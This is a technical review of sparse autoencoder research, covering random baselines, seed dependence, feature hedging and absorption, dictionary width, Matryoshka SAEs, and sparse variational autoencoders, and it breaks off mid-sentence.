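In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) question whether automated interpretability scores reflect what a model has learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. If the scores reflect learning, SAEs trained on the random copies should score much worse.

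Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the activation had dimensions, with 32 active per token. An explanation's score measured how accurately a language model could use it to judge whether the tokens highlighted in a text matched the latent's activity. For the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were near chance when every occurrence of a token received a new random vector, so scoring above chance required some consistent structure in the input. In smaller models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that automated scores distinguish trained from random one-layer transformers.

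Text already has a sparse structure, and a random network may simply preserve it. Suppose the input to a layer is *x* = *Dz*, where *z* lists a few active properties and *D* contains their directions. Multiplying *x* by any weight matrix *W* gives

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

The result is another sparse combination of the same properties, represented by different directions. An SAE could recover those properties even though the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues found some support for this in small simulations, which also suggested that random layers might increase sparsity. They did not establish which effect explains the results for language models.

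The scores missed a difference between the latents from trained and random networks. In random networks, many latents responded to only one or a few tokens, which made them easy to describe, so they scored well. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as we would expect if they represented more abstract features. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude that a high average score is not sufficient evidence that an SAE has found learned features, not that SAEs find none. Expansion factors from 16 to 128 gave similar results on one model, so the problem is with the scoring more than the width of the SAE.

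### Random dictionaries

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model but held parts of the SAE at or near their random starting values. Their main tests used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and SAEs with 73,728 latents, an expansion factor of 32. In one version they fixed every decoder direction, and in another they fixed the encoder weights. In a third, the soft-frozen decoder, each decoder direction could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

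The soft-frozen version nearly matched fully trained SAEs on explained variance (0.79, compared with 0.85 for a JumpReLU SAE) and automated interpretability score (0.88, compared with 0.90 for a BatchTopK SAE). It matched or beat the fully trained SAE on RAVEL, which tests whether editing latents can change one fact about an entity without changing others.

But a soft-frozen dictionary is far from random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a similarity of about 0.6 to almost any target. In 2,304 dimensions, the closest of 73,728 uniformly random directions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.1 to a given target. The soft-frozen version can therefore learn a lot. Its success suggests that the tests are insensitive to the exact directions, but not that learning them is unnecessary.

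The completely frozen versions better show what randomness can achieve. Their explained variance was only about 0.6, and their RAVEL scores were roughly 0.6, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 after full training. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. Despite these substantial losses, when Korznikov and colleagues predicted each concept from a single latent, a frozen decoder matched full training at 0.70, and a frozen encoder reached 0.65.

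Width itself may inflate this last result, because some of the tens of thousands of latents will correlate with a concept by chance, and the test selects the best one. This is a reason to compare a wide dictionary with a random one of the same width. The effect may be limited, though, since Kantamneni and colleagues found that making trained dictionaries wider hardly improved their probes.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each input combined about 20 of them, and each SAE had exactly 3,200 latents. A feature counted as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only three features, although its reconstructions explained about 67% of the variance. When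 some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%, mostly the most common ones.

These dictionaries had the right width and sparsity, so the two together do not guarantee recovery. The problem is also very hard. For 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, the coherence guarantee from sparse coding covers at most five active latents, and these inputs had four times as many. TopK still succeeded when the features were equally common, so recovery was possible in that case. The poor results for rare features are more worrying, because finding them is one of the main reasons to use a wide dictionary.

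### Different seeds, different latents

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether two SAEs learn the same dictionary when only their random starting weights differ. They paired the latents of the two SAEs one to one to maximize average similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a pair as shared if it appeared in both pairings and had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

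Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained with different seeds on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. Among nine such SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a typical one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. On Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 latents and different seeds shared only 30%.

Unshared latents were less interpretable on average than shared ones, but many had clear explanations. For example, one SAE had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of Supreme Court cases, while its closest counterpart in the other SAE responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. A researcher who trained only the second SAE might not learn that an SAE could pick out these country names.

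Overlap fell as Paulo and Belrose added latents while keeping other settings fixed. It also fell when more latents were active at once, and rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. A wider dictionary may therefore contain more readable latents but be less reproducible as a whole. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

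*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also notes that, without further assumptions, no unsupervised method can reliably separate features that always occur together, so some ambiguity would remain however wide the dictionary is.

### What each encoder can detect

Training runs with different seeds may also learn different latents if some features are not single directions, because directions can approximate such features in several ways. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) examines which arrangements of concepts each encoder can detect. It looks at the region of activation space where a latent is active. For the latent to stand for one concept, this region must contain the activations with that concept and exclude the others.

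| Encoder | Region where a latent is active | Concepts that no flat boundary separates | Concepts with different numbers of dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | One side of a flat boundary | No | Yes |
| JumpReLU | One side of a flat boundary | No | Yes |
| TopK | A set of pyramid-shaped regions | To some extent, if their angles differ | No |

For example, suppose a model places small, medium and large objects at positions 1, 2 and 3 along a line. A ReLU latent that is active at position 2 must also be active at 1 or 3, so no latent can stand for medium objects alone. Adding latents doesn't help, because each one is active on everything to one side of some point. If one latent is active from position 2 upwards and another only at position 3, a reader could infer that an object is medium when only the first is active, but the concept would then no longer correspond to a single latent.

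TopK keeps only the largest latents for each input, so a latent can be active in a middle region and inactive on either side of it. But the number of active latents is fixed, which is a problem if concepts need different numbers of latents. For example, a model may represent whether a statement is true along one direction and the days of the week in a plane.

In experiments on artificial data and real activations, Hindupur and colleagues found that SAEs missed concepts that did not fit their encoder's assumptions. They designed an encoder, SpaDE, that detected some of these concepts. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) adds that a group of latents can capture a curved concept if their directions together span the space it occupies. Extra width may then help reconstruction, but a reader has to recognise that the latents belong together.

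### Noise in the benchmarks

Many comparisons between SAEs use *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests that includes automated interpretability, probing and RAVEL. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) repeatedly ran these tests on one Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the tests' random seeds. Based on the variation in scores, Chanin calculated that two single runs must differ by at least 0.016 on automated interpretability, or 0.035 on probing with a single latent, for the difference to count as reliable.

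By this standard, some of the near matches that Korznikov and colleagues report are ambiguous. In their overall summary, a baseline scores 0.69 on single-latent probing and full training scores 0.72, a difference within the noise of single runs. The interpretability scores, 0.87 and 0.90, also differ by 0.03, but that difference would be reliable if their SAEs had similar noise. Full training may therefore have a small but real advantage in interpretability.

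Two other tests have worse problems. One measures whether removing a few latents removes a bias from a classifier, and the other measures whether removing the latents for one class damages only that class's probe. When the tests removed 500 latents, both scores fell as Chanin trained the SAEs, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better. Chanin also compared four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, training each with three seeds. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

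This audit weakens claims that one SAE design is slightly better than another, but it doesn't overturn the negative results on probing. The most reliable test Chanin found uses the 113 data sets from Kantamneni and colleagues. Automated interpretability scores were also repeatable, but Heap and colleagues showed that even repeatable scores can be similar for trained and random networks.

### Finding unknown concepts

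Peng and colleagues accept that simpler methods often work better when researchers start with a concept and want to detect it or add it to a model's output, as in the tests by Kantamneni and Wu. They argue that SAEs are more useful when researchers are looking for unknown concepts, such as the properties of a headline that predict clicks. A linear probe cannot find these properties by itself, because someone has to specify the property before training it.

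They cite two kinds of success. Movva and colleagues used SAEs to propose concepts that predict how much readers engage with a headline or which party a speaker in Congress belongs to. Lindsey and colleagues used related methods to find out what a language model represents while it adds numbers or writes a poem. The researchers may recognize the concepts when they see them, but they did not know in advance which ones would matter.

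This distinction explains much of the conflicting evidence, but it does not show that SAEs are the best method of discovery. That would require comparing them with other ways to generate candidates, such as ICA, clustering, or asking a language model to read the texts. The comparison by Huben and colleagues is closer to such a test because most of its alternatives are also unsupervised. In that comparison, the SAE's advantage was large in early layers and small in late ones.

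How serious the other failures are also depends on the purpose. A researcher looking for properties that predict clicks can check each candidate on new headlines, so it matters less that training with another seed would have produced different ones. A wide dictionary is useful here because it offers more candidates, although more of them will seem to predict clicks by chance. Someone who wants to verify that a model has no dangerous feature needs a complete list of its features, and the results on rare features and different seeds suggest that current SAEs do not provide one.

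## What happens when the same dictionary is made narrower or wider

The width of an SAE affects what its individual latents represent. If a dictionary has too few latents, each one tends to pick up parts of features that have no latent of their own. Adding latents reduces this mixing, but latents for general features can then be inactive in cases that more specific latents cover.

### Too few latents: feature hedging

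Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained SAEs with a single latent on artificial data with two features. Each feature, when present, added a vector of length 1, perpendicular to the other feature's vector. Ideally, the latent would represent one feature and ignore the other. It did so when the features were independent, although the decoder's constant offset picked up the average amount of feature 2. When feature 2 occurred only together with feature 1, in a fifth of the inputs that contained feature 1, the latent pointed mainly along feature 1 but included feature 2 about a quarter as strongly. Chanin and his co-authors call this feature hedging.

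Mixing the two features in one direction lowers squared error. Suppose 30% of inputs contain only feature 1, 10% contain both features, and the rest contain neither. Suppose also that the encoder and decoder use the same direction, so the SAE reconstructs the part of each input along it.

| Direction of the latent | Error, feature 1 alone | Error, both features | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
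| Feature 1 only: (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
| Mostly feature 1: (0.957, 0.290) | 0.084 | 0.445 | 0.070 |
| Equal parts: (0.707, 0.707) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.150 |

The second direction has the lowest possible error. PCA would give the same direction if it did not first subtract the mean, so this SAE behaves like a linear bottleneck with one latent. Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss for the same probabilities and found that it was lowest at a direction between the two features, with or without an L1 penalty.

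Hedging also occurs when the two features are only correlated. In another experiment, feature 2 was present in 20% of the inputs with feature 1 and 10% of the inputs without it. The latent mixed the features when the L1 coefficient was 0.001 but not when it was 0.1, because mixing made the latent active on inputs that contained feature 2 alone, which a sparsity penalty discourages. With the two percentages reversed, the latent included a negative amount of feature 2. A stronger penalty did not help, because the negative part never makes the latent more active. Adding a second latent solved the problem in both experiments, even with a weak penalty.

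### Hedging in a language model

Nobody knows which features an SAE for a language model is missing, so Chanin and colleagues measure hedging indirectly. They add 64 latents to a trained SAE, continue training, and examine how the decoder directions of the old latents change. If an old latent had included part of a feature that now has its own latent, it should lose that part. In the example above, the old latent's direction would change from (0.957, 0.290) to (1, 0), a change of length 0.290 along the new latent's direction.

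The hedging degree averages this length over all the old latents, using the whole space spanned by the new directions, and then subtracts the length that lies in the space spanned by 64 random directions. The subtraction is needed because 64 random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically capture about a sixth of the length of an unrelated change. To exclude the effect of longer training, Chanin and his co-authors continue training a copy without the additional latents and measure the changes relative to it.

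Hedging was measured in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents. The activations have 2,304 dimensions, so the expansion factors range from about 0.06 to 28. Hedging fell sharply as width increased but was still above zero at 65,536 latents. It was far more severe at 4,096 latents and below, a range that includes all the undercomplete SAEs tested. The layer and the number of active latents had smaller effects than width.

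These results favour wide dictionaries, though the measure may exaggerate the benefit. Adding 64 latents widens an SAE with 128 latents by 50%, but one with 65,536 latents by only 0.1%. Fewer of the larger SAE's old latents are likely to be related to any of the new ones, so the average change could be small even if many latents still mix features.

One experiment added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents. The new latent responded to CSS style sheets in HTML code; these style sheets control the appearance of web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link style sheets. The old latent had therefore included part of a closely related feature, as expected from the toy experiments.

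### Feature splitting and combined features

A wider dictionary often replaces one latent with several more specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites an example from Bricken and colleagues, who found three base64 latents that replaced a single latent in a smaller SAE.

Splitting can be harmless. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with an uppercase "L" in a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents. A reader can recognise both and combine them if the distinction doesn't matter. The researchers predicted a token's first letter from one latent, then from two, and so on, and counted a split whenever an additional latent raised the F1 score, which combines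 precision and recall, by more than 0.03. Splitting was more common in sparser SAEs.

Latents in a wide dictionary can also combine features that a narrower dictionary keeps separate. Leask and colleagues give the example of objects with one of three colours and one of three shapes. An SAE with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two latents. An SAE with nine latents can have one for every combination, so a blue square activates only one.

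The sparsity penalty favours the second code even if colour and shape are independent. Suppose the directions for blue and square are perpendicular and have length 1. Two separate latents, each with a value of 1, add a total of 2*λ* to an L1 loss. A single latent whose direction has length 1 and lies halfway between blue and square needs a value of √2, which adds 1.41*λ*. Both codes reconstruct the blue square exactly, so the combined latent gives a lower loss, although the dictionary no longer has a latent for blue. With ten colours and ten shapes, this solution requires 100 latents instead of 20, so only a wide dictionary has room for it.

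### Feature absorption

A latent may seem to represent cities in the United States but stay inactive for New York and Detroit, which have latents of their own. *Feature Hedging* uses this example to illustrate feature absorption, a problem that Chanin and colleagues identified in 2024. Someone who looked only at texts that activate the latent would not notice these exceptions.

Absorption occurs when a specific feature always comes with a more general one. For example, the token "short" always comes with the feature "starts with S". If each feature has its own latent, both latents must be active for "short". The SAE can instead add the direction for "starts with S" to the decoder direction of the "short" latent, and leave the general latent inactive for this token. As with the blue square, the reconstruction is still exact and the L1 penalty falls from 2*λ* to 1.41*λ*.

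An encoder can easily learn this exception. Let *f*₀ be the direction of the general feature and *f*₁ the direction of the specific one, where both again have length 1 and are perpendicular. If the general latent uses the encoder direction *f*₀ − *f*₁, its value is 1 when only the general feature is present and 0 when both are. Its decoder direction is still *f*₀, so comparing decoder directions with known features would not reveal the exception.

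Chanin and colleagues produced this solution in an SAE with four latents, trained on exactly four features. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only together with another, the general latent became inactive whenever the specific feature was present, and the specific latent's decoder direction combined the two features. Absorption therefore doesn't require more latents than features. If the SAE has only one latent for such a pair, the result is hedging instead.

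Absorption was studied in the language model Gemma 2 2B using the task of identifying a token's first letter. A linear probe trained for each letter was compared with the SAE latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. No Gemma Scope SAE performed as well as the probes. Latents from the sparsest SAEs had high precision but missed many tokens that began with the letter, while those from less sparse SAEs found more of these tokens but made more false detections.

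One latent for tokens that start with S had an F1 score of 0.81 but was inactive on "short". A second latent responded to variants of that word. Its similarity to the probe's direction was only 0.12, about a fifth of the first latent's, but its value on "short" was about five times the first latent's usual value, so it contributed about as much information about the first letter. Setting the second latent to zero strongly reduced the model's preference for S, but this no longer had a significant effect when the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the latent. This is strong evidence that the model used the absorbed part of the latent to identify the letter.

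The absorption rate automatically measures such cases as a share of the tokens the probe classifies correctly. One of these tokens counts as absorbed if all the letter's main latents are inactive and one other latent both points at least slightly in the probe's direction and has a much larger effect on the answer than any other latent. The rate was higher in sparser SAEs, and higher in Gemma Scope SAEs with about 65,000 latents than in those with about 16,000. Absorption also occurred in SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

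Chanin and colleagues think the absorption rate is an underestimate, because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent is only weakened. They chose the metric's thresholds by inspecting examples, and the metric doesn't work in the last layers of Gemma, where the model has already copied the information to another token. First letters are unusually simple features, but many important features have more specific cases. If deception were such a feature, a general latent for it might miss the kinds of deception that had their own latents.

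| | Feature hedging | Feature absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | A latent includes part of a feature that has no latent | A general latent is inactive where a specific one is active |
| Features affected | Correlated features | A specific feature that implies a general one |
| Main cause | Squared error | Pressure for sparsity |
| Effect of a wider dictionary | Usually less severe | Usually more severe |

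### Does any width give the correct units?

If there were an ideal width, it would presumably give what Leask and colleagues call canonical units. A set of units is canonical if it is unique, contains everything needed, and cannot be divided into smaller parts. The different dictionaries that Paulo and Belrose obtained from different seeds are already a problem for uniqueness. Leask and his co-authors tested the other two properties by comparing eight SAEs of different widths for a middle layer of GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions. Here are five of the SAEs:

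| Latents | Expansion factor | Average number active | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 1 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 2 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 6,144 | 8 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 24,576 | 32 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 98,304 | 128 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

The falling error could mean that wider SAEs find features the narrower ones missed, or that they represent the same features more precisely. To tell which, Leask and his co-authors inserted latents from a wide SAE into a narrower one, a method they call stitching. If an inserted latent reduces the error, it adds something the narrower SAE was missing. If it increases the error, the narrower SAE already represents the same thing, and the reconstruction now contains it twice. In that case, the researchers replace the old latents with the new ones.

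Testing every combination would take too long, so they used the similarity of decoder directions as a guide. For GPT-2, latents whose cosine similarity to every latent in the narrower SAE was below 0.7 usually reduced the error. By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second SAE were new compared with the first. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterpart had a similarity of about 0.3. On texts where this latent was active, the narrower SAE's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the wider one's rose from 2.23 to 2.52.

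The smaller dictionaries are therefore incomplete, and a wider one helps partly because it covers features they miss. The other 879 latents in the second SAE resembled latents that the first already had. Some resembled several of those latents at once, which suggests that they combined features, as in the blue square example.

Leask and colleagues tested whether the latents of a wide SAE are indivisible by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and represented each of the 49,152 directions with about four of them. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of such parts, GPT-4o-mini identified the original latent among five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. The parts also resembled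 the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents.

The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the listed parts do not fully account for the Einstein latent. The rest may be reconstruction error or specific to Einstein. A network could also have a separate feature for Einstein whose direction is close to those for scientists and Germany, since toy networks sometimes place related features close together. The experiment doesn't settle whether the language model itself builds Einstein out of these parts. It does show that a wide SAE can use one latent for something that a narrower SAE represents with several, and that both descriptions are readable. Leask and his co-authors conclude that the best width depends on the task, but they studied only two models and did not include SAEs with millions of latents.

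### Many latents for one curved feature

Feature splitting could stop once every specific feature had its own latent, but a continuous feature can always be divided further. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) models activations as sums of features that can each occupy several dimensions. In one experiment, an SAE with an L1 penalty reconstructed points on a circle, and it could slightly reduce its loss by using more latents, each active on a smaller part of the circle.

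A calculation shows why the improvement is small but never stops. Suppose *n* decoder directions of length 1 are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1. The best exact code for any point on the circle uses the two directions on either side of it. If neighbouring directions are *α* radians apart, the average sum of the latents is tan(*α*/2)/(*α*/2).

| Latents on the circle | Share of the circle on which each is active | Average sum of the latents |
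|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/2 | 1.273 |
| 8 | 1/4 | 1.055 |
| 16 | 1/8 | 1.013 |
| 32 | 1/16 | 1.003 |

Four latents are enough for perfect reconstruction, so the others only reduce the penalty. The sum can approach 1 but never reach it, so a wider dictionary always has a slightly lower loss. An SAE that encodes in one pass would only approximate these codes, but the penalty would still favor a wider dictionary.

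This incentive can compete with the search for rare features. With *λ* = 0.1, going from 8 to 16 latents on the circle lowers the loss by about 0.004 each time the circular feature occurs, or 0.0005 per additional latent. Giving one latent to an unrepresented feature of the same strength lowers the loss by about 0.9 each time that feature occurs. Covering the circle more finely is therefore the better use of a latent if the circular feature is more than about 1,700 times as common as the unrepresented one. Frequencies in language do differ by this much, since some properties apply to nearly every token and others to fewer than one in a million. A wide SAE could then have far more active latents than features it has found.

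Latents that divide a circular feature among themselves may all have clear descriptions, because each responds to a narrow range of the feature. But a bottleneck autoencoder with a nonlinear decoder would need only one or two latents for the whole circle, just as it needs few latents for other data near a low-dimensional surface.

### Matryoshka SAEs

One way to avoid choosing a single width is to train several at once. Matryoshka SAEs contain nested dictionaries of increasing size. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) defines sizes *m*₁ < *m*₂ < … < *m*ₙ and trains the SAE to reconstruct the input from its first *m*₁ latents alone, from its first *m*₂, and so on. The loss is the sum of the losses at all sizes. The designer can fix the sizes in advance or draw them at random for each batch.

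Matryoshka SAEs discourage absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary has a latent for "starts with S" but none for "short". If the general latent were inactive for "short", the smallest dictionary would lose that information and its error would rise. This exception would still make the full dictionary's code sparser, but training also penalises the smallest dictionary's error. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), these SAEs tend to perform best or close to best in tests of probing and concept removal, and their performance holds steady or improves as the dictionary grows. However, the same useful features may not reappear in another training run or at another level of sparsity.

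The inner dictionaries are narrow SAEs, so hedging returns. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and his co-authors tried to balance hedging and absorption by multiplying the loss of each inner dictionary by a weight *β*. Hedging adds part of a specific feature to the general latent's encoder direction, while absorption subtracts it, so the right weight might make the two cancel out. In a toy example with one general feature and three equally common specific ones, *β* = 0.25 worked almost perfectly. When the three specific features were present in 2%, 20% and 50% of the inputs with the general feature, no single weight worked for all of them. The best compromise, about 0.17, left slight absorption of the rarest and slight hedging of the most common. Both examples started from the correct dictionary, so they show which solutions training moves away from, but not whether it would find a good one from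 a random initialization.

They also trained Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with nested sizes of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768. Each dictionary had 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, which gave the smallest a weight of about 0.32. This weighting did better than both equal weights and an ordinary SAE on tests of probing and feature splitting, and it kept absorption low. The best weights differed between two concept-removal tests, and Chanin and his co-authors could not fully explain why. Chanin's later audit found serious problems with both tests, so they are weak evidence for any particular weight.

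### Description length as a criterion

Choosing a dictionary's width by reconstruction error and sparsity alone favours extremely wide and sparse dictionaries. Ayonrinde and Pearce (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose using the minimum description length principle to choose the SAE that accurately describes the activations in the fewest bits. Unlike L0, the number of bits depends on how many latents there are to choose from.

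Minimising description length instead of L0 can remove the incentive to combine features, as the example of the coloured shapes shows. If all nine combinations of three colours and three shapes are equally common, naming the colour takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and naming the shape takes the same, for a total of 3.17 bits. Naming the combination with a single latent also takes log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. The description is therefore equally long with separate latents, although their L0 is twice as high. If we also count the bits needed to communicate the dictionary, describing six directions takes fewer bits than describing nine.

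However, the result depends on how we write down the code. If a method records which two of the six latents are active but ignores the fact that one must be a colour and the other a shape, it has to distinguish 15 pairs, which takes 3.91 bits. It would therefore favour the combined latents. Similarly, in absorption, once a description includes "short", adding that the token starts with S should take no more bits, but only if the method uses the relation between the two. Ayonrinde and Pearce therefore suggest SAEs with a hierarchical structure.

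They tested the criterion on SAEs for MNIST digits. Latents that represented substantial line segments scored best, ahead of memorised whole digits and tiny fragments. Whole digits would allow very sparse codes but require a huge dictionary, and fragments would need many active latents for each image. The preference for line segments seems sensible, but digits are much simpler than a language model's activations. Bricken and colleagues had found that a similar measure generally didn't match their own judgement of language-model SAEs.

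Ayonrinde and Pearce also require that people can understand each feature separately, a property they call independent additivity. A short description does not guarantee this property. An absorbed feature violates it, because a reader can't interpret an inactive "starts with S" latent without checking whether a more specific latent is active.

### Widths chosen in practice

Researchers usually choose a width by trying several. In *ELROND*, Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026) found no reason to expand the code. They studied diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, and looked for directions that vary the images a single prompt produces. Their SAEs reconstructed gradients instead of activations. Each gradient indicates how to change the vector for a word, such as "monster", to make one generated image more like another. The vectors had 2,048 dimensions, and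 32 latents were active at a time.

| Latents | Expansion factor | Never active | Active at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1 | 551 | 1,497 |
| 4,096 | 2 | 1,868 | 2,228 |
| 8,192 | 4 | 5,041 | 3,151 |
| 16,384 | 8 | 11,896 | 4,488 |
| 32,768 | 16 | 26,245 | 6,523 |
| 65,536 | 32 | 56,308 | 9,228 |

Skierś and colleagues chose an expansion factor of 1 because most of the additional latents were never active. This was reasonable for efficiency, but the table does not show that there were no more directions to find. Each doubling of the width increased the number of active latents by 41% to 49%, with no sign of levelling off. The widest SAE also had more latents than the 50,000 gradients in its training set, so many would probably have stayed inactive whatever the data contained. The comparison did not test whether the additional directions were useful.

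The data was also unusually narrow, since all the gradients concerned variations of one word in one prompt, while SAEs for language models have to cover text on every subject. In a separate analysis, PCA found only 74 significant components for "monster". Sparsity was still useful without expansion. The researchers used their directions to restore variety to a faster version of the image generator and compared the results with images from the original. SAE directions gave a closer match than principal components for all five words tested, though the SAE also supplied many more directions to choose from.

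*PHYSSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026) found that wider dictionaries had latents that correlated better with physical quantities, such as the steepness of a wave. It compared SAEs with 128, 256 and 512 latents on 128-dimensional activations from networks that solve differential equations, and identified the latent that correlated best with each quantity. For Burgers' equation, a model of fluid flow, the average best correlation rose from 0.855 to 0.928 and then 0.964. For the heat equation, it rose only from 0.815 to 0.836.

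Some of this improvement may again come simply from choosing the best latent from a larger set. The codes were also not very sparse. In the main experiments, between 77 and 141 latents were active on average for 128-dimensional inputs. Any 129 directions in 128 dimensions are linearly dependent, so the general guarantee of a unique sparsest code covers at most 64 active latents. When Patil and colleagues trained SAEs with different seeds, the matched directions had an average similarity of 0.33 to 0.37, and 1% to 2% of the pairs exceeded 0.7.

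In *Med-SegLens*, Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli (2026) chose an intermediate expansion factor of 16 for networks that outline tumours in brain scans. They found that smaller factors gave broader, less interpretable latents, while larger ones gave latents with clearer single meanings but made them more likely to split. Their choice depended on how much detail they wanted, as Leask and colleagues would expect. Trying several widths works best when they can be compared on a task. Someone using an SAE to look for unknown features has no such task, and may need to examine several dictionaries to see which latents appear, split or stop activating as the width changes.

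## Variational autoencoders with wide, sparse codes

An autoencoder can combine the noisy latents of a VAE with the long, mostly inactive code of an SAE. A standard VAE with a linear decoder gains nothing from having more latents than input dimensions, but this limit depends on its Gaussian prior and on how noise reaches its decoder. Researchers have changed both, and the results depend largely on whether the noise can affect which latents are active.

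### Priors that favour zeros

*Sparse-Coding Variational Auto-Encoders* (Barello, Charles and Pillow, 2018) adds an encoder network to Olshausen and Field's sparse coding. The decoder is still linear, the code has more latents than the image patch has pixels, and the prior is sparse or heavy-tailed instead of Gaussian. The encoder works in a single pass, like an SAE's, but it outputs a distribution over codes, so training accounts for the uncertainty in each code. On natural images, the model did better on test data than sparse coding models fitted with earlier methods.

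The prior can make the additional latents useful. Under a Gaussian prior, perpendicular directions can already reach the highest likelihood. Under a heavy-tailed prior, the likelihood also depends on whether a few strong components describe each input, so overlapping directions can improve the fit. But training does not always find good directions. Jiang and de la Iglesia (2021), in *Improved Training of Sparse Coding Variational Autoencoder via Weight Normalization*, found that training the encoder and decoder together left many decoder directions looking like noise. Keeping every direction at length 1, as Bricken and colleagues do in their SAEs, was critical to fixing this.

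A heavy-tailed prior makes most latents small, but a random draw from it is never exactly zero. Under a spike-and-slab distribution, a latent is exactly zero with probability 1 − *γ* (the spike) and otherwise comes from a continuous distribution, usually a Gaussian (the slab). For each input, the encoder outputs *γ* as well as a mean and a standard deviation for each latent.

The KL term then has two parts. The first is the usual Gaussian formula multiplied by *γ*, so it is zero for a latent that is certainly off. The second compares *γ* with the prior probability of being active. *Variational Sparse Paired Autoencoders (vsPAIR) for Inverse Problems and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses the same prior probability for every latent and every input. If this probability is 0.01, a latent that is certainly on adds ln 100, or 4.61 nats, to the second part, and one that is certainly off adds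 only 0.01 nats. For a code with 1,000 latents, five of them active, this second part totals about 33 nats, close to the roughly 30 nats of information needed to specify which five are active.

Tonolini, Jensen and Murray-Smith (2019), in *Variational Sparse Coding*, tested a more flexible version on drawings of faces. A mouth, eyes, a hat and a bow tie each appeared in half of the drawings, and 18 variables controlled their details. A β-VAE with 60 latents spread these variables over many latents without separating them well. The spike-and-slab model, also given 60 latents, used only 20 and mostly encoded the four attributes in separate groups of latents. The code had more latents than there were variables but fewer than there were pixels, so the experiment did not test an overcomplete code.

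The on-off choices make such models hard to train. Tonolini and colleagues found that when the prior probability of a latent being active was low, a few latents could end up storing most of the information while the others were zero for almost every input. They prevented this by fixing the slab to a standard Gaussian at the start of training. The model could then record information only through which latents were active, so different inputs had to activate different ones.

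An on-off choice also has no useful derivative, so Tonolini and colleagues replaced it with a smooth approximation during training. Fallah and Rozell (2022), in *Variational Sparse Coding with Learned Thresholding*, argue that such approximations can give poor gradients. They draw each latent from a Laplace distribution with mean *μ* and scale *b*, and set it to zero if the draw is within *λ* of *μ*. This happens with probability 1 − e^(−*λ*/*b*), which is 90% when *λ* is 2.3 times *b*. They ignore the threshold when computing gradients. With a linear decoder, their method outperformed Gaussian, Laplace and spike-and-slab alternatives on the image patches that Olshausen and Field had used. The code had 256 latents for 256 pixels, so this did not test an overcomplete code either.

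### Fixed and adaptive sparsity

A code's sparsity is fixed if it uses the same subset of latents for every input, and adaptive if the subset changes from input to input. An SAE has adaptive sparsity, so it can keep a latent for postal reform that is inactive for most speeches. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* why a standard VAE tends towards fixed sparsity instead.

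In an SAE, a latent that is not needed is zero, and the decoder can ignore it. In a VAE, an unneeded latent has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the decoder receives random noise. With a linear decoder whose directions are *vⱼ*, the expected squared error for one input is

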